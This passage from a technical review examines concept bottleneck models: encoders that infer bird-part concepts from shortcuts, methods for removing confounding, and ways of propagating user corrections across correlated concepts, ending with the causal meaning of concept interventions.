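The plain model mostly used the right shape in the drawings, even though its score in the adversarial search was 1.000. On the birds, masking one part rather than another made little difference. In one example, the estimate of tail colour stayed the same when the tail was blacked out, and Raman and colleagues conclude that the encoder infers the colour from the body or head. They point out that some photographs hide the tail, so an encoder has to use other parts to match the label.

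The masking results don't support Raman and colleagues' recommendation to use models with richer concept representations. In the drawings, the concept embedding model responded almost as much to the wrong shape as to the right one, and on the photographs it barely responded to either mask. They based the recommendation partly on that model's lower score, 0.724, in the adversarial search on the drawings.

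Their other recommendation, more varied training data, has better support. They measured the largest gap between the encoder's estimates for images with the same value of a concept. The gap shrank as the training data covered more combinations of concepts, falling to 0.06 for the drawings and 0.14 for CUB and COCO when the data covered half of the available combinations.

A theorem in the same paper explains why the combinations matter. Suppose the encoder already estimates some concepts perfectly, and $s$ of them can serve as cues for another concept. Each cue occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of the images, and when it occurs, the other concept has the value it suggests with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Then an encoder that uses only the cues can estimate the other concept with an error of at most

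$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

For example, suppose five features of the head and body each occur in half the photographs, and each goes with a white tail 95 per cent of the time. The error bound is $0.05 + 0.5^5$, or about 8 per cent, so an encoder could be about 92 per cent accurate on tail colour without using the tail. The second term assumes that the features occur independently, since five features that always appear together are no more useful than one. The theorem shows that such an encoder exists, but not that training will produce it.

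### How species labels encourage shortcuts

Labels can make a model more likely to learn these shortcuts. Saralajew and colleagues point out that if an encoder followed the annotators' marks for each CUB photograph, its predictions would often differ from the species-level labels. The predictions of Koh and colleagues' encoders rarely differ from those labels. Annotator error aside, an encoder that correctly predicts the colour of a hidden tail must be using something other than the tail.

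Saralajew and colleagues limited the area of the image that each concept estimate could use, to see how much the rest of the image contributes. With a standard network, a simple classifier identified the species from the concept estimates in 72 per cent of test images. This fell to 43 per cent when each estimate had to come from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and to 16 per cent with patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Concept accuracy fell too, from 95.8 to 90.4 and then 76.2 per cent, because small patches also cut off shapes and patterns that the encoder needs.

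Each estimate could be traced to a patch of the photograph. With species-level labels, the most influential patch was near the right part for 80 per cent of the head concepts tested but only 18 per cent of the body concepts. The model often used the head to estimate the colour of the body, wings or tail, since the head helps identify the species and the species determines every label. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59 per cent for the head and 46 per cent for the body, but still only 8 per cent for the tail and 4 per cent for the legs. Restricting an encoder to small patches therefore doesn't ensure that it uses the right ones.

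Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. In a concept embedding model, the concept's estimated probability fell by only 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the described part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases. Someone watching the concept values would have had little warning of these changes.

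This affects corrections because, in sequential and joint training, $f$ learns to predict the target from the encoder's concept estimates. If the estimate for "curved beak" actually depends on cues to the species elsewhere in the photograph, $f$ learns to use it as evidence of the species. A user who checks the beak and enters the result then supplies a different kind of evidence. Saralajew and colleagues argue this but did not test corrections.

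Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, report a more reassuring result. They trained five joint models on CUB, and when they combined the encoder from one with the label predictor from another, accuracy fell by only 0.49 percentage points on average. The same swap reduced accuracy to chance in a synthetic task with little weight on the concept loss, so the test can detect when an encoder passes information in a form that only its own label predictor can use.

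However, the exchange can't detect a shortcut that all the encoders have learned, and all five trained on the same photographs. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez note that if wings always appear against a blue background, an encoder may use the blue as evidence of wings, even when it is trained on concept labels.

### Using the target to remove confounding

Sometimes the surroundings mislead the annotators as well as the encoder. In one CUB photograph of a pelagic cormorant, the image's colour and reflections apparently led the annotator to mark the bird's back as definitely green. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) treats such influences as a confounder, a hidden variable that affects both the pixels and the concept labels and so makes them correlated.

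Their causal graph has arrows from the target $y$ to the unconfounded concepts $d$, and from $d$ to the pixels $x$. The confounder $u$ affects both $x$ and the recorded concepts $c$. A direct arrow from $y$ to $x$ allows for an incomplete concept set. The equations are

$$d = f_1(y) + \varepsilon_d, \qquad c = d + h(u), \qquad x = f_2(u,d) + f_3(y) + \varepsilon_x,$$

where the $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise.

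To remove the influence of $u$, they use an instrument, which is a variable correlated with the quantity of interest but independent of the confounder. Economists use instruments to isolate variation that the confounder can't have caused. Here the target itself is the instrument. Averaging the recorded concepts over all cases with the same target gives

$$E[c \mid y] = f_1(y) + E[h(u)] + E[\varepsilon_d].$$

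If $u$ and $\varepsilon_d$ are independent of $y$, the last two terms are the same for every species, so differences between the species averages come only from $f_1(y)$. The method replaces each photograph's concept labels with the averages for its species and trains the encoder to predict those averages from the pixels. The label predictor then learns to predict the species from the encoder's output, taking the uncertainty of the estimates into account.

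In synthetic data that followed this graph, the method recovered the unconfounded concepts more accurately than ordinary training, whose bias didn't disappear with more data. On CUB, the correct species was among the model's five best guesses for 49.3 per cent of test photographs, up from 39.5 per cent. The average rank correlation between the encoder's estimates and the species averages rose from 0.406 to 0.508. The new estimate for whether the cormorant had a green back was 0.11, close to the species average of 0.12.

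The CUB results are weak evidence that the method removed confounding. The method trains its encoder on species averages, so the encoder's predictions should match those averages more closely whether or not the averages are unbiased. The averages also contain a lot of information about the species, which by itself could improve the species predictions.

The central assumption, that $u$ is independent of $y$, is plausible for a passing cloud or a camera's colour cast but not for habitat. Suppose annotators wrongly mark a grey back as green in 30 per cent of forest photographs and never over water. If two grey-backed species each appear in forests half the time, both species' averages for green backs rise by 0.15 and the error cancels out in the comparison. If one appears in forests 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the averages rise by 0.27 and 0.03, and the method treats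 the difference of 0.24 as a real difference between the birds. In the TravelingBirds training images, the species determines the type of scene, so the assumption fails completely.

Like CUB's majority vote, averaging turns labels for individual photographs into labels for whole species. Labels of that kind led the encoder to use the head in the tests by Saralajew and colleagues, so the method could strengthen one shortcut while removing another. For the knee X-rays, even the arrow from target to concepts is doubtful, because readers base the severity grade partly on the findings. Anything that distorts the findings could then distort the grade too, which would make the grade an invalid instrument.

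### Letting people check the evidence

Another approach is to let people decide what counts as evidence for a concept. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) does this for tabular data such as medical records. The algorithm proposes links between recorded features and concepts, and the user accepts or rejects each one. A clinician might reject "other insomnia" as evidence of "anxiety", even if including it would improve predictions of psychiatric outcomes. The concept is present if the record contains at least one accepted feature, so a rejected feature can't affect it. Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method with simulated users. The method depends on named features, so it doesn't suit images represented as single pixels.

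For images, Colamonaco and colleagues use prototypes, which are example image parts that a person can inspect. A segmentation network first divides the image into parts. The model then matches each part to its prototypes and looks up their concept values in a table. If a user finds a patch of sky listed under "black wings", she can delete that prototype or change its concepts, which can correct several concept estimates at once in every image that matches the prototype. Because the model masks everything outside a part, pixels there can't affect the concepts it assigns to that part. This protection depends on how well the image is segmented. Saralajew and colleagues note that on CUB the model has no segmentation network and treats the whole photograph as one part, so it doesn't separate the bird from its background.

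## What should happen to the other concepts when one is corrected?

Suppose a birdwatcher corrects a bottleneck model by telling it that the bird in a photograph has grey wings. As Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) point out in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, so a person who had misjudged the wings would reconsider the tail too. But in a plain bottleneck model, overwriting the wing value leaves the tail estimate unchanged.

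This is the right procedure if the concepts are independent once the features are known, that is, if

$$p(c_1, \dots, c_k \mid x) = \prod_i p(c_i \mid x).$$

In that case, knowing about the wings adds nothing about the tail that isn't already in the photograph. If the condition fails, overwriting discards some of the information in the user's correction. Propagation uses that information to update the concepts she did not correct.

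### How far should the second estimate move?

Take two numerical concepts with estimates $\mu_1 = E[c_1 \mid x]$ and $\mu_2 = E[c_2 \mid x]$. The user finds the true value of $c_1$. The difference $c_1 - \mu_1$ is the surprise. Now split the error in the second estimate into a part proportional to the surprise and a remainder $r$:

$$c_2 - \mu_2 = b\,(c_1 - \mu_1) + r.$$

Choose $b$ so that $r$ is uncorrelated with $c_1$ given the features. This requires $\mathrm{Cov}(c_1, c_2 \mid x) - b\,\mathrm{Var}(c_1 \mid x) = 0$, which fixes $b$. If the two concepts are jointly Gaussian given $x$, uncorrelated also means independent, so knowing $c_1$ reveals nothing about $r$, and $r$ averages zero. The updated estimate is therefore

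$$E[c_2 \mid x, c_1] = \mu_2 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c_1, c_2 \mid x)}{\mathrm{Var}(c_1 \mid x)}\,(c_1 - \mu_1).$$

For other distributions, this is still the best update that is linear in the surprise. The update describes what to believe about a bird after looking at its wings, and doesn't imply that painting the wings would change the tail.

Suppose both concepts have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the target is $y = c_1 + 2c_2$. The user finds that $c_1$ is one unit above its estimate. Overwriting raises the prediction by 1. If the features carry no information about either concept, propagation also raises the estimate of $c_2$ by 0.6, so the prediction rises by $1 + 2 \times 0.6 = 2.2$.

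Features usually do carry information. Suppose they contain a separate reading of each concept, equal to the true value plus independent noise with variance $s$. Once the user knows $c_1$, there are two sources of evidence about $c_2$. The correlation suggests $0.6\,c_1$, with error variance $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, and the reading of $c_2$ has error variance $s$. The best combination weights each by the inverse of its error variance, which gives the correlation a share of $s/(0.64+s)$. The second estimate therefore moves by

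$$b = 0.6 \times \frac{s}{0.64 + s}$$

for each unit of surprise. With $s = 1$, $b$ is about 0.37 and the prediction moves by about 1.73. With $s = 0.1$, $b$ is about 0.08 and the prediction moves by about 1.16, hardly more than with overwriting.

The correlation between the concepts is 0.6 in all three cases, but the correlation that remains after seeing the features differs, and the update should use only the latter. A designer who used the 0.6 measured in the training labels would count the evidence twice, because the second estimate already reflects the reading of $c_2$. At $s = 0.1$ the prediction would move by 2.2 instead of 1.16, a much larger error than overwriting produces. At $s = 0.64$ the two methods produce equally large errors.

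The remaining correlation can even have the opposite sign. Suppose two findings are independent across patients, but the X-ray shows only their sum, for example as a single bright area that could come from a bone spur or from hardened bone. If the spur accounts for one unit more of the brightness than the model estimated, hardened bone must account for one unit less. If $y = c_1 + 2c_2$, where $c_1$ is the spur and $c_2$ is the hardened bone, correcting the spur should lower the prediction by 1, but overwriting $c_1$ alone raises it by 1.

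### Is any correlation left in practice?

Here "the features" means whatever the encoder extracts from them. The encoder that predicted a bird's colours from the background made its wing and tail errors together. The photograph may show the tail clearly, but that encoder doesn't use the tail region, so the corrected wing colour still provides a great deal of information about the tail colour. Propagation can therefore help more when an encoder relies on shortcuts than when it predicts each part's colour from that part alone.

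*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a plain bottleneck model on the CUB bird photographs got 96.4 per cent of individual concept values right, and got all 112 right in 36.4 per cent of photographs. If errors were independent, at most $0.964^{112}$, or about 1.6 per cent, of photographs would be free of them. The errors are instead clustered in fewer than two thirds of the photographs, which have about six each, compared with an average of four across all photographs. Some of this clustering must come from photographs that are hard to read in every respect, and the errors within one such photograph may still be uncorrelated. But the clustering is also consistent with a mistake about one concept often signalling mistakes about others.

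### Learning the correlation directly

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the Gaussian update into the model. Their concepts are yes-or-no properties, so they apply the normal distribution to the logits. For each image, the encoder returns a vector of means $\mu(x)$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma(x)$, and the model then draws

$$\eta \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)\big), \qquad c_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(\eta_i)\big).$$

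To limit leakage, the label predictor receives the sampled zeros and ones instead of probabilities. The model averages its predictions over 100 samples.

During training, the model also draws 100 logit vectors per image, calculates how probable each one makes the complete list of true concept labels, and averages those probabilities:

$$-\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_i p\big(c_i \mid \eta_i^{(m)}\big).$$

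Because the product over concepts comes before the average, the loss is lower when individual samples get whole combinations right. If an image could show either grey wings with a grey tail or brown wings with a brown tail, logits that rise and fall together fit the labels better than logits that vary separately. The loss has two other terms, one for errors in predicting the target and one that penalises the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$. These entries represent direct links between pairs of concepts, so the penalty discourages links that the data don't support.

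When the user corrects a set $S$ of concepts, the means of the remaining set $U$ follow the matrix form of the two-concept formula:

$$\bar\mu_U = \mu_U + \Sigma_{U,S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S).$$

This again requires choosing which logit $\eta'_S$ stands for "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training logits, but that choice can now move other concepts in the wrong direction. Suppose the model already gives "yellow breast" a logit of 5 and the percentile is 4. When a user confirms the yellow breast, the surprise is $4 - 5 = -1$, and the update lowers the estimate for a yellow belly.

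Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore choose $\eta'_S$ by optimisation. They look for the logits that make the user's answers most probable, subject to two constraints: each logit must move in the direction of the answer, and the whole vector must stay inside the model's 99 per cent confidence region,

$$(\eta'_S - \mu_S)^\top \Sigma_{S,S}^{-1} (\eta'_S - \mu_S) \le \chi^2_{|S|,\,0.99}.$$

When only one concept is corrected, the solution lies on the edge of the region, about 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. Every other logit moves by 2.58 times the product of its own standard deviation and its remaining correlation with the corrected concept. For example, if "grey tail" has a logit of 0 with standard deviation 1 and a remaining correlation of 0.5 with "grey wings", confirming "grey wings" raises the probability of "grey tail" from 50 to 78 per cent.

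Under this rule, the shift depends on the standard deviation of the corrected logit's distribution but not on how surprising the answer was. Confirming a concept that the model already rated at 99 per cent can therefore shift the other concepts as much as overturning a wrong estimate does, whereas a full Bayesian update would barely change them. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first reduces this problem, because the near-certain ones then come last.

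The model can also use one covariance matrix for every image. This makes it easier for a user to see which concepts the model links, but it assumes that the remaining correlation does not vary between images. In the two-concept example it should vary, because a sharp photograph leaves less correlation than a blurred one. Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend a separate matrix for each image unless there is good reason to think the dependencies are fixed.

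Retraining isn't always an option. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of medical software that a regulator has already approved, where a retrained model might need a new approval. They instead freeze a trained bottleneck model, use its concept estimates as the means, and train only a small extra module that supplies the covariance. Switching the module off restores the original model's predictions exactly.

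### Learning the relations with a neural network

A covariance matrix describes only linear relations between pairs of logits. It can't express a rule such as "a grey tail is likely if the wings or the back are grey, but not if both are". Energy-based models can. An energy is a number that is low when its arguments fit together. Xu and colleagues train three networks, for image and class, image and concepts, and concepts and class, and add them up:

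$$E(x,c,y) = E_{\text{class}}(x,y) + \lambda_c \sum_i E_{\text{concept}}(x,c_i) + \lambda_g E_{\text{global}}(c,y).$$

The third term links the concepts to one another. To apply a correction, the model fixes the concepts in $S$ at their true values and assigns the rest, together with the class, the probability

$$p(c_U, y \mid x, c_S) = \frac{e^{-E(x,c,y)}}{\sum_{y'}\sum_{c'_U} e^{-E(x,\,c_S,\,c'_U,\,y')}}.$$

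In an invented example with one class and weights of 1, the image alone gives "grey tail" an energy 1 higher than "no grey tail", so its probability is $1/(1+e)$, or about 27 per cent. The global term is 2 lower for grey wings with a grey tail than for grey wings without one. Once the user confirms the grey wings, this difference is added to the one from the image, so "grey tail" has an energy 1 lower than "no grey tail" and its probability rises to about 73 per cent.

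The denominator is hard to compute because, with one of 112 concepts corrected, it sums over $2^{111}$ combinations of the others for each of 200 species. For ordinary predictions, Xu and colleagues avoid such a sum by letting concept and class values vary continuously between 0 and 1 and using gradient descent to find a combination with low energy. Each prediction then requires a small optimisation rather than one pass through a network, and the search may not find the best combination.

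Concept realignment takes a more direct route. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a small network $v$ that takes the partly corrected list of concepts and returns a revised list. The procedure then restores the user's values, in case $v$ has changed them:

$$u_i = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{if } i \in S, \\ v_i\big(\hat c^{(S)}\big) & \text{if } i \notin S. \end{cases}$$

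Training $v$ involves simulating whole sequences of corrections. At each step, the most uncertain concept receives its true value, $v$ revises the others, and the loss compares the result with all the true labels. The revised list also determines which concept comes next. If grey wings have made a grey tail nearly certain, the user is asked about a concept that is still uncertain instead of the tail. In the experiments, using the revised list only for the prediction, and not for choosing the next concept, gave a much smaller benefit.

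This network receives the encoder's estimates as input and learns from examples how much a correction adds to them, so nobody has to specify a distribution or calculate a remaining correlation. It also shouldn't double-count the evidence in the way that raw label correlations do. It can be trained on top of a frozen model, and a version trained together with IntCEM also worked. One weakness is that $v$ receives only the list of values, without a marker for those that came from the user, so it can barely distinguish a confident estimate of 0.99 from a confirmed 1.

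### Gains and costs

For a plain sequential model on CUB, Singhi and colleagues needed 13 corrections per image to raise accuracy from about 68 to 90 per cent. Accuracy levelled off at 93.9 per cent with all concepts corrected, and the model reached that level after about 24 corrections without realignment and about 16 with it. On the animal photographs in AwA2, reaching 98 per cent took 19 corrections without realignment and 12 with it.

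The paper also claims a reduction of more than 70 per cent in the corrections needed, but this figure is for reducing error in the concepts, not in the target. On AwA2, cutting the concept loss to a tenth took about 16 corrections instead of more than 60. For the final classification, the reduction described above is closer to a third. On CelebA, with eight attributes chosen because they were balanced, there was little to gain. The area under the accuracy curve rose from 280.7 to 284.3, and accuracy stayed below 38 per cent even after every correction.

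On the CUB bird dataset, a simpler change, training $f$ on true concept values, helped more than revising the other concepts through realignment. Singhi and colleagues' independently trained model, whose $f$ learned this way, had an area under the accuracy curve of 2,653 without realignment, compared with 2,461 for the sequential model and 2,511 for the sequential model with realignment. Adding realignment to the independent model raised its area to 2,678.

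Without corrections, the stochastic model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues was about as accurate as its competitors. On CUB, the version with a covariance for each image reached 69.9 per cent, against 67.7 per cent for a comparable bottleneck model and 69.6 per cent for a concept embedding model. Its concept and target accuracy then rose more steeply with the first few corrections. An older design, which predicts the concepts in sequence and feeds each into the next, also captured dependencies but took 15 times as long to run on the test set. The older design caught up only when nearly all concepts had been corrected, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute to its $f$ being trained independently.

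The stochastic model's probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning that concepts rated at 80 per cent were present closer to 80 per cent of the time. The average gap on CUB was 1.85 percentage points, down from 2.44 for the bottleneck model. This makes the ranking by uncertainty more reliable. The main drawback is memory use, because the matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts. It holds 6,328 numbers per image for 112 concepts, and almost 400,000 for the 892 concepts in one experiment, where the researchers cut the number of samples from 100 to 10 to save memory.

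Hoffmann and colleagues compared the stochastic model with their post-hoc version on CUB, using one covariance matrix for all images. The area under the correction curve runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy without corrections | Area under accuracy curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 67.4% | 0.955 | 7,204 s |
| Stochastic | 65.5% | 0.967 | 8,134 s |
| Post-hoc stochastic | 68.4% | 0.968 | 740 s |
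| Post-hoc, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 14,084 s |

The 740 seconds cover only the added module. If the bottleneck model must be trained first, the total is 7,944 seconds, which saves little time over training the stochastic model from scratch. The post-hoc version also improved more slowly than the stochastic one over the first few corrections, which would matter most to a busy user. Simulating random corrections during training closed much of that gap but took longer than training the whole stochastic model.

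More accurate concepts don't guarantee a more accurate final prediction. The energy-based model got all 112 bird concepts right in 71.3 per cent of photographs, compared with 39.6 per cent for the concept embedding model, and its concept accuracy stayed higher at every level of correction. But when concepts were corrected, it predicted species less accurately than both the plain bottleneck and the concept embedding model. Xu and colleagues explain that the other two have strict bottlenecks, so a few correct concepts have a large effect. Their model has a side channel, the term $E_{\text{class}}$, which connects the image directly to the species. Without that term, species accuracy before any correction fell from 81.2 to 72.6 per cent, and with that term alone it was 82.5 per cent. Most of the prediction apparently comes through the side channel, which corrections don't affect.

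All these bird experiments used species-level labels, which make propagation in particular look more effective. Each species has a fixed list of concepts, so each correction rules out some species, and propagation then shifts the other concepts towards the lists of those that remain. A model that identifies the species can fill in its whole list, which would also help to explain why the energy-based model so often gets every concept right. The experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, avoid fixed lists for each class, but their concept labels came from a vision-language model. When the concepts to correct were chosen at random, the first few corrections improved the stochastic model's concept accuracy without a matching gain in target accuracy, probably because those labels are noisy.

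Propagation also spreads the user's mistakes to other concepts. In the two-concept example with uninformative features, a false report that $c_1$ is one unit higher moves the prediction by 2.2, compared with 1 under overwriting. If the user's reports have error variance $q$, the update should divide by $\mathrm{Var}(c_1 \mid x) + q$ instead of $\mathrm{Var}(c_1 \mid x)$, and $c_1$ itself should move only part of the way to the reported value. With $q = 1$, the prediction would move by 1.1 instead of 2.2. Vandenhirtz and colleagues list user uncertainty among the problems their method leaves open.

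### When the learned relations are wrong

Propagation needs a reliable source of relations between concepts, and a model's internal representation may not be one. Raman and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits in which each of the ten digits always appeared in its own colour, so digit and colour were perfectly correlated. They took a vector for each concept from a trained model and checked whether the nearest vector to "digit 2" was the vector for the colour of the twos.

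For concept embedding models, the nearest vector was the wrong one for 13 per cent of concepts on average, though this varied widely between training runs. When the vectors were built from how often concepts occur together in the labels, the nearest one was always right. The failure shows that concepts which always occur together don't necessarily lie close together inside the model. It doesn't prove that the model would misread a digit or its colour, because it concerns only the geometry of averaged vectors.

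They then used the vectors to propagate corrections to other concepts. For each uncorrected concept, their algorithm finds the nearest corrected concepts and replaces the encoder's estimate with the average of those concepts' true values. If the nearest neighbours of "grey tail" are "grey wings" and "grey back", and the user has marked one present and the other absent, the estimate for "grey tail" becomes 0.5. With vectors from the label counts, propagation improved accuracy on CUB when the user had corrected between 20 and 80 per cent of the concepts. With vectors from the concept embedding model, or from another common method of finding concept directions in a network, accuracy on CUB fell by up to 10 per cent compared with no propagation.

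The algorithm discards the encoder's estimate for every concept that has a corrected neighbour, so it behaves as if the features carried no information. Ignoring the encoder loses less when the encoder is worse, which fits the finding that the gain was larger for models trained for 25 or 50 rounds than for 100. A model trained for 50 rounds with good vectors also beat one trained for 100 rounds with none. On a set of chest X-rays, corrections had little effect on the prediction in the first place.

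### Several concepts from one hospital record

The way a dataset is put together can also create relations between concepts. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used records of 1,953 intensive care patients to identify acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure that hospitals often fail to record. A clinician who reviewed the records found ARDS in 1,030 of the patients.

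The model's first group of concepts comes from measurements and diagnostic codes, such as scores for the failure of individual organs. For the second group, a language model answers yes-or-no questions about the clinical notes. It checks discharge summaries for pneumonia, aspiration (inhaled stomach contents or other material), pancreatitis, cardiac arrest and lung injury from transfusion. It also checks radiology reports for shadows on both lungs, and heart ultrasound reports for cardiac failure. The full model joins the two groups into one list and predicts the diagnosis from it. Narain and colleagues report that the added concepts improved performance by 8 to 10 per cent, and that targeted corrections fixed the predictions for misclassified patients.

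There are some medical reasons to link these concepts. Cardiac failure is an alternative explanation for poor oxygen levels, much as hardened bone was for the bright area on the X-ray. The concepts are also linked by the extraction method. The language model reads a long document in chunks, and a concept counts as present if the answer for any chunk is yes. If each chunk has a 5 per cent chance of a false yes, a summary with one chunk produces a false "pneumonia" 5 per cent of the time, and one with four chunks does so 19 per cent of the time. The same holds for "pancreatitis" and every other concept from that summary. A clinician who finds one false yes has therefore learned that the summary is probably long, and should be more suspicious of the other yeses, even if the diseases are unrelated.

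A stochastic model could learn such links from the training errors, while a table of medical associations would not include them. The result for the recovered patients also calls for some caution, because one of the extracted concepts is the language model's overall assessment of whether the patient had ARDS, and correcting it comes close to entering the diagnosis. The clinician also based the labels on the same kinds of notes that the concepts come from, so concepts and target share a source, as they did with the knee X-rays.

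### If the correlations change after training

All these methods learn the relations between concepts from the training data and keep using them after training. In the coloured digits, the digit determines the colour. If the twos were later green instead of red, a user who entered "digit 2" would push the model towards "red", even though the encoder could have detected the green from the pixels.

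The two-concept example shows how much the correlation must change between training and use before propagation does harm. Suppose the model was trained on data in which the concepts had a correlation of 0.6 and the readings had noise variance 1. The table gives the average squared error of the second estimate after the user corrects the first, when the correlation in use differs from 0.6.

| Correlation in use | Overwriting | Propagation |
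|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (as in training) | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| −0.6 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Overwriting gets worse too, because the encoder relies on the old correlation when it uses each reading to adjust the other estimate. Propagation relies on that correlation a second time, so it deteriorates faster and remains the better method only while the correlation stays above about 0.37. Accurate features limit the damage. With noise variance 0.1 and a correlation that has dropped to 0, the errors of the two methods differ by less than 2 per cent. A model that gains a lot from propagation because its features are poor therefore also has the most to lose when the correlation shifts.

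Xu and colleagues tested their model on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds change after training. It identified 58.4 per cent of the birds, compared with 51.8 per cent for the best of the original bottleneck models. This shift makes the features less reliable but doesn't change the birds' combinations of concepts, so the learned relations between concepts still hold, which favours propagation. A harder test would keep the backgrounds and change which concepts occur together, for example by training on adult birds and testing on young ones with different plumage.

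One practical advantage of the explicit covariance matrix is that a user who knows two concepts are no longer correlated could set their entry to zero, an option that Vandenhirtz and colleagues mention but leave for later work. With the post-hoc version, a hospital could also switch the module off or retrain it on recent patients without changing the rest of the model, although the frozen encoder's estimates would still reflect the old correlations. A realignment network has no single entry to edit, and it is also sensitive to the order of corrections. In the experiments of Singhi and colleagues, when corrections came in random order, a network trained on correcting the most uncertain concepts first worked less well than one trained on random order. Doctors and birdwatchers follow neither order but correct what they happen to notice, so the pattern of corrections can shift even when the patients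 and birds stay the same.

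## Does changing a concept in the model show what would happen in the world?

When a radiologist changes "bone spur" from absent to present, she is usually correcting the model's description of the knee. She could also overwrite the value to estimate what would happen if a surgeon removed the spur. The model does the same calculation in both cases, but the right answers can differ.

In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling is a good sign of arthritis but doesn't cause it. Making a healthy knee swell wouldn't give anyone arthritis, but entering the true value for swelling into the model can still improve its prediction.

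In an invented example, half of a clinic's patients have arthritis. Knees are swollen in 80 per cent of patients with arthritis and 20 per cent of those without. Of every 100 patients, 50 therefore have swollen knees, and 40 of those 50 have arthritis. A model whose only concept is swelling learns to estimate the probability of arthritis as 0.8 for a swollen knee and 0.2 otherwise. If the encoder misses the swelling and a doctor corrects the concept's value, the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.8, as it should.

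Suppose a patient with a swollen knee applies ice until the swelling is gone, and the doctor takes a new image. The model's output falls from 0.8 to 0.2, but the ice hasn't changed the arthritis. The model learned the link between swelling and arthritis from patients who hadn't used ice.

### Observing a value and setting it

Causal inference uses the do-operator to distinguish intervening on a variable from observing it. The expression $do(c=1)$ means that someone sets $c$ to 1, regardless of what normally determines it. In a causal graph, this deletes every arrow that leads into $c$, fixes its value and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) uses the example of a sprinkler. Once someone turns it off by hand, its usual causes no longer affect it. Ordinary conditioning, as in $P(y \mid c=1)$, keeps all the arrows and selects the cases in which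 $c$ happens to be 1.

In the knee example, the only arrow runs from arthritis to swelling. Setting the swelling deletes that arrow, so $P(y=1 \mid do(c=0))$ is 0.5, the same as for the whole clinic, while $P(y=1 \mid c=0)$ is 0.2. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a hidden cause completely determines two variables. If one variable is observed to be 1, the other is certain to be 1, but setting one to 1 doesn't change the other's probability.

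The question "what if there is swelling?" can therefore mean four things. In the table, we assume that $f$ was trained on true concept values and that the encoder predicts swelling for 90 per cent of swollen knees and 10 per cent of knees without swelling.

| Question | Quantity | Swelling present | Swelling absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is arthritis, given what someone has observed? | $P(y=1 \mid c)$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
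| What does the model return if a user overwrites its value? | $f(c)$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| What does the model return, on average, if the real swelling changes? | $E[f(g(x)) \mid do(c)]$ | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| How likely is arthritis if the real swelling changes? | $P(y=1 \mid do(c))$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 0.74 is the average of 0.8 for the 90 per cent of swollen knees that the encoder recognises and 0.2 for the rest. If the encoder instead recognised swelling by a knee brace that these patients tend to wear, ice wouldn't change the output, because the brace would still be in the picture. The 0.5 is an average over all patients. For the patient treated with ice, the probability of arthritis is still 0.8, because her doctor saw the swelling before it went down.

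A doctor who corrects the model wants to know how likely arthritis is, given what she has seen and everything else in the image. Almudévar and colleagues accordingly describe a concept intervention as an attempt to estimate $p(\hat y \mid c_j = \alpha, x)$, which is conditioning. Overwriting the concept gives the same answer here only because the model has one concept and $f$ was trained on its true values. Someone choosing a treatment needs the probability of arthritis after a real change, which none of the model's outputs provides.

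### One correlation, three causal graphs

With several concepts, the effect of a real change also depends on how the concepts cause one another. Suppose the earlier two concepts, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.6, cause the target through $y = c_1 + 2c_2$, and someone raises $c_1$ by one unit in the world.

If $c_1$ causes $c_2$, then $c_2 = 0.6\,c_1 + e$, where $e$ is independent noise. Raising $c_1$ by 1 raises $c_2$ by 0.6, so $y$ rises by $1 + 2 \times 0.6 = 2.2$. If $c_2$ causes $c_1$ instead, the do-operator deletes the arrow from $c_2$ to $c_1$, so $c_2$ doesn't change and $y$ rises by 1. If a third variable causes both concepts, $y$ also rises by 1.

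| Source of the correlation | Rise in $y$ after a real change in $c_1$ | Rise in the estimate after learning that $c_1$ is one unit higher | Rise after overwriting $c_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ causes $c_2$ | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| $c_2$ causes $c_1$ | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| A shared cause | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |

The column for learning assumes that the features carry no information about either concept. If all the variables are Gaussian, the three graphs fit any dataset equally well, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Overwriting gives the effect of changing $c_1$ while holding $c_2$ fixed, which equals the full effect unless $c_1$ causes $c_2$.

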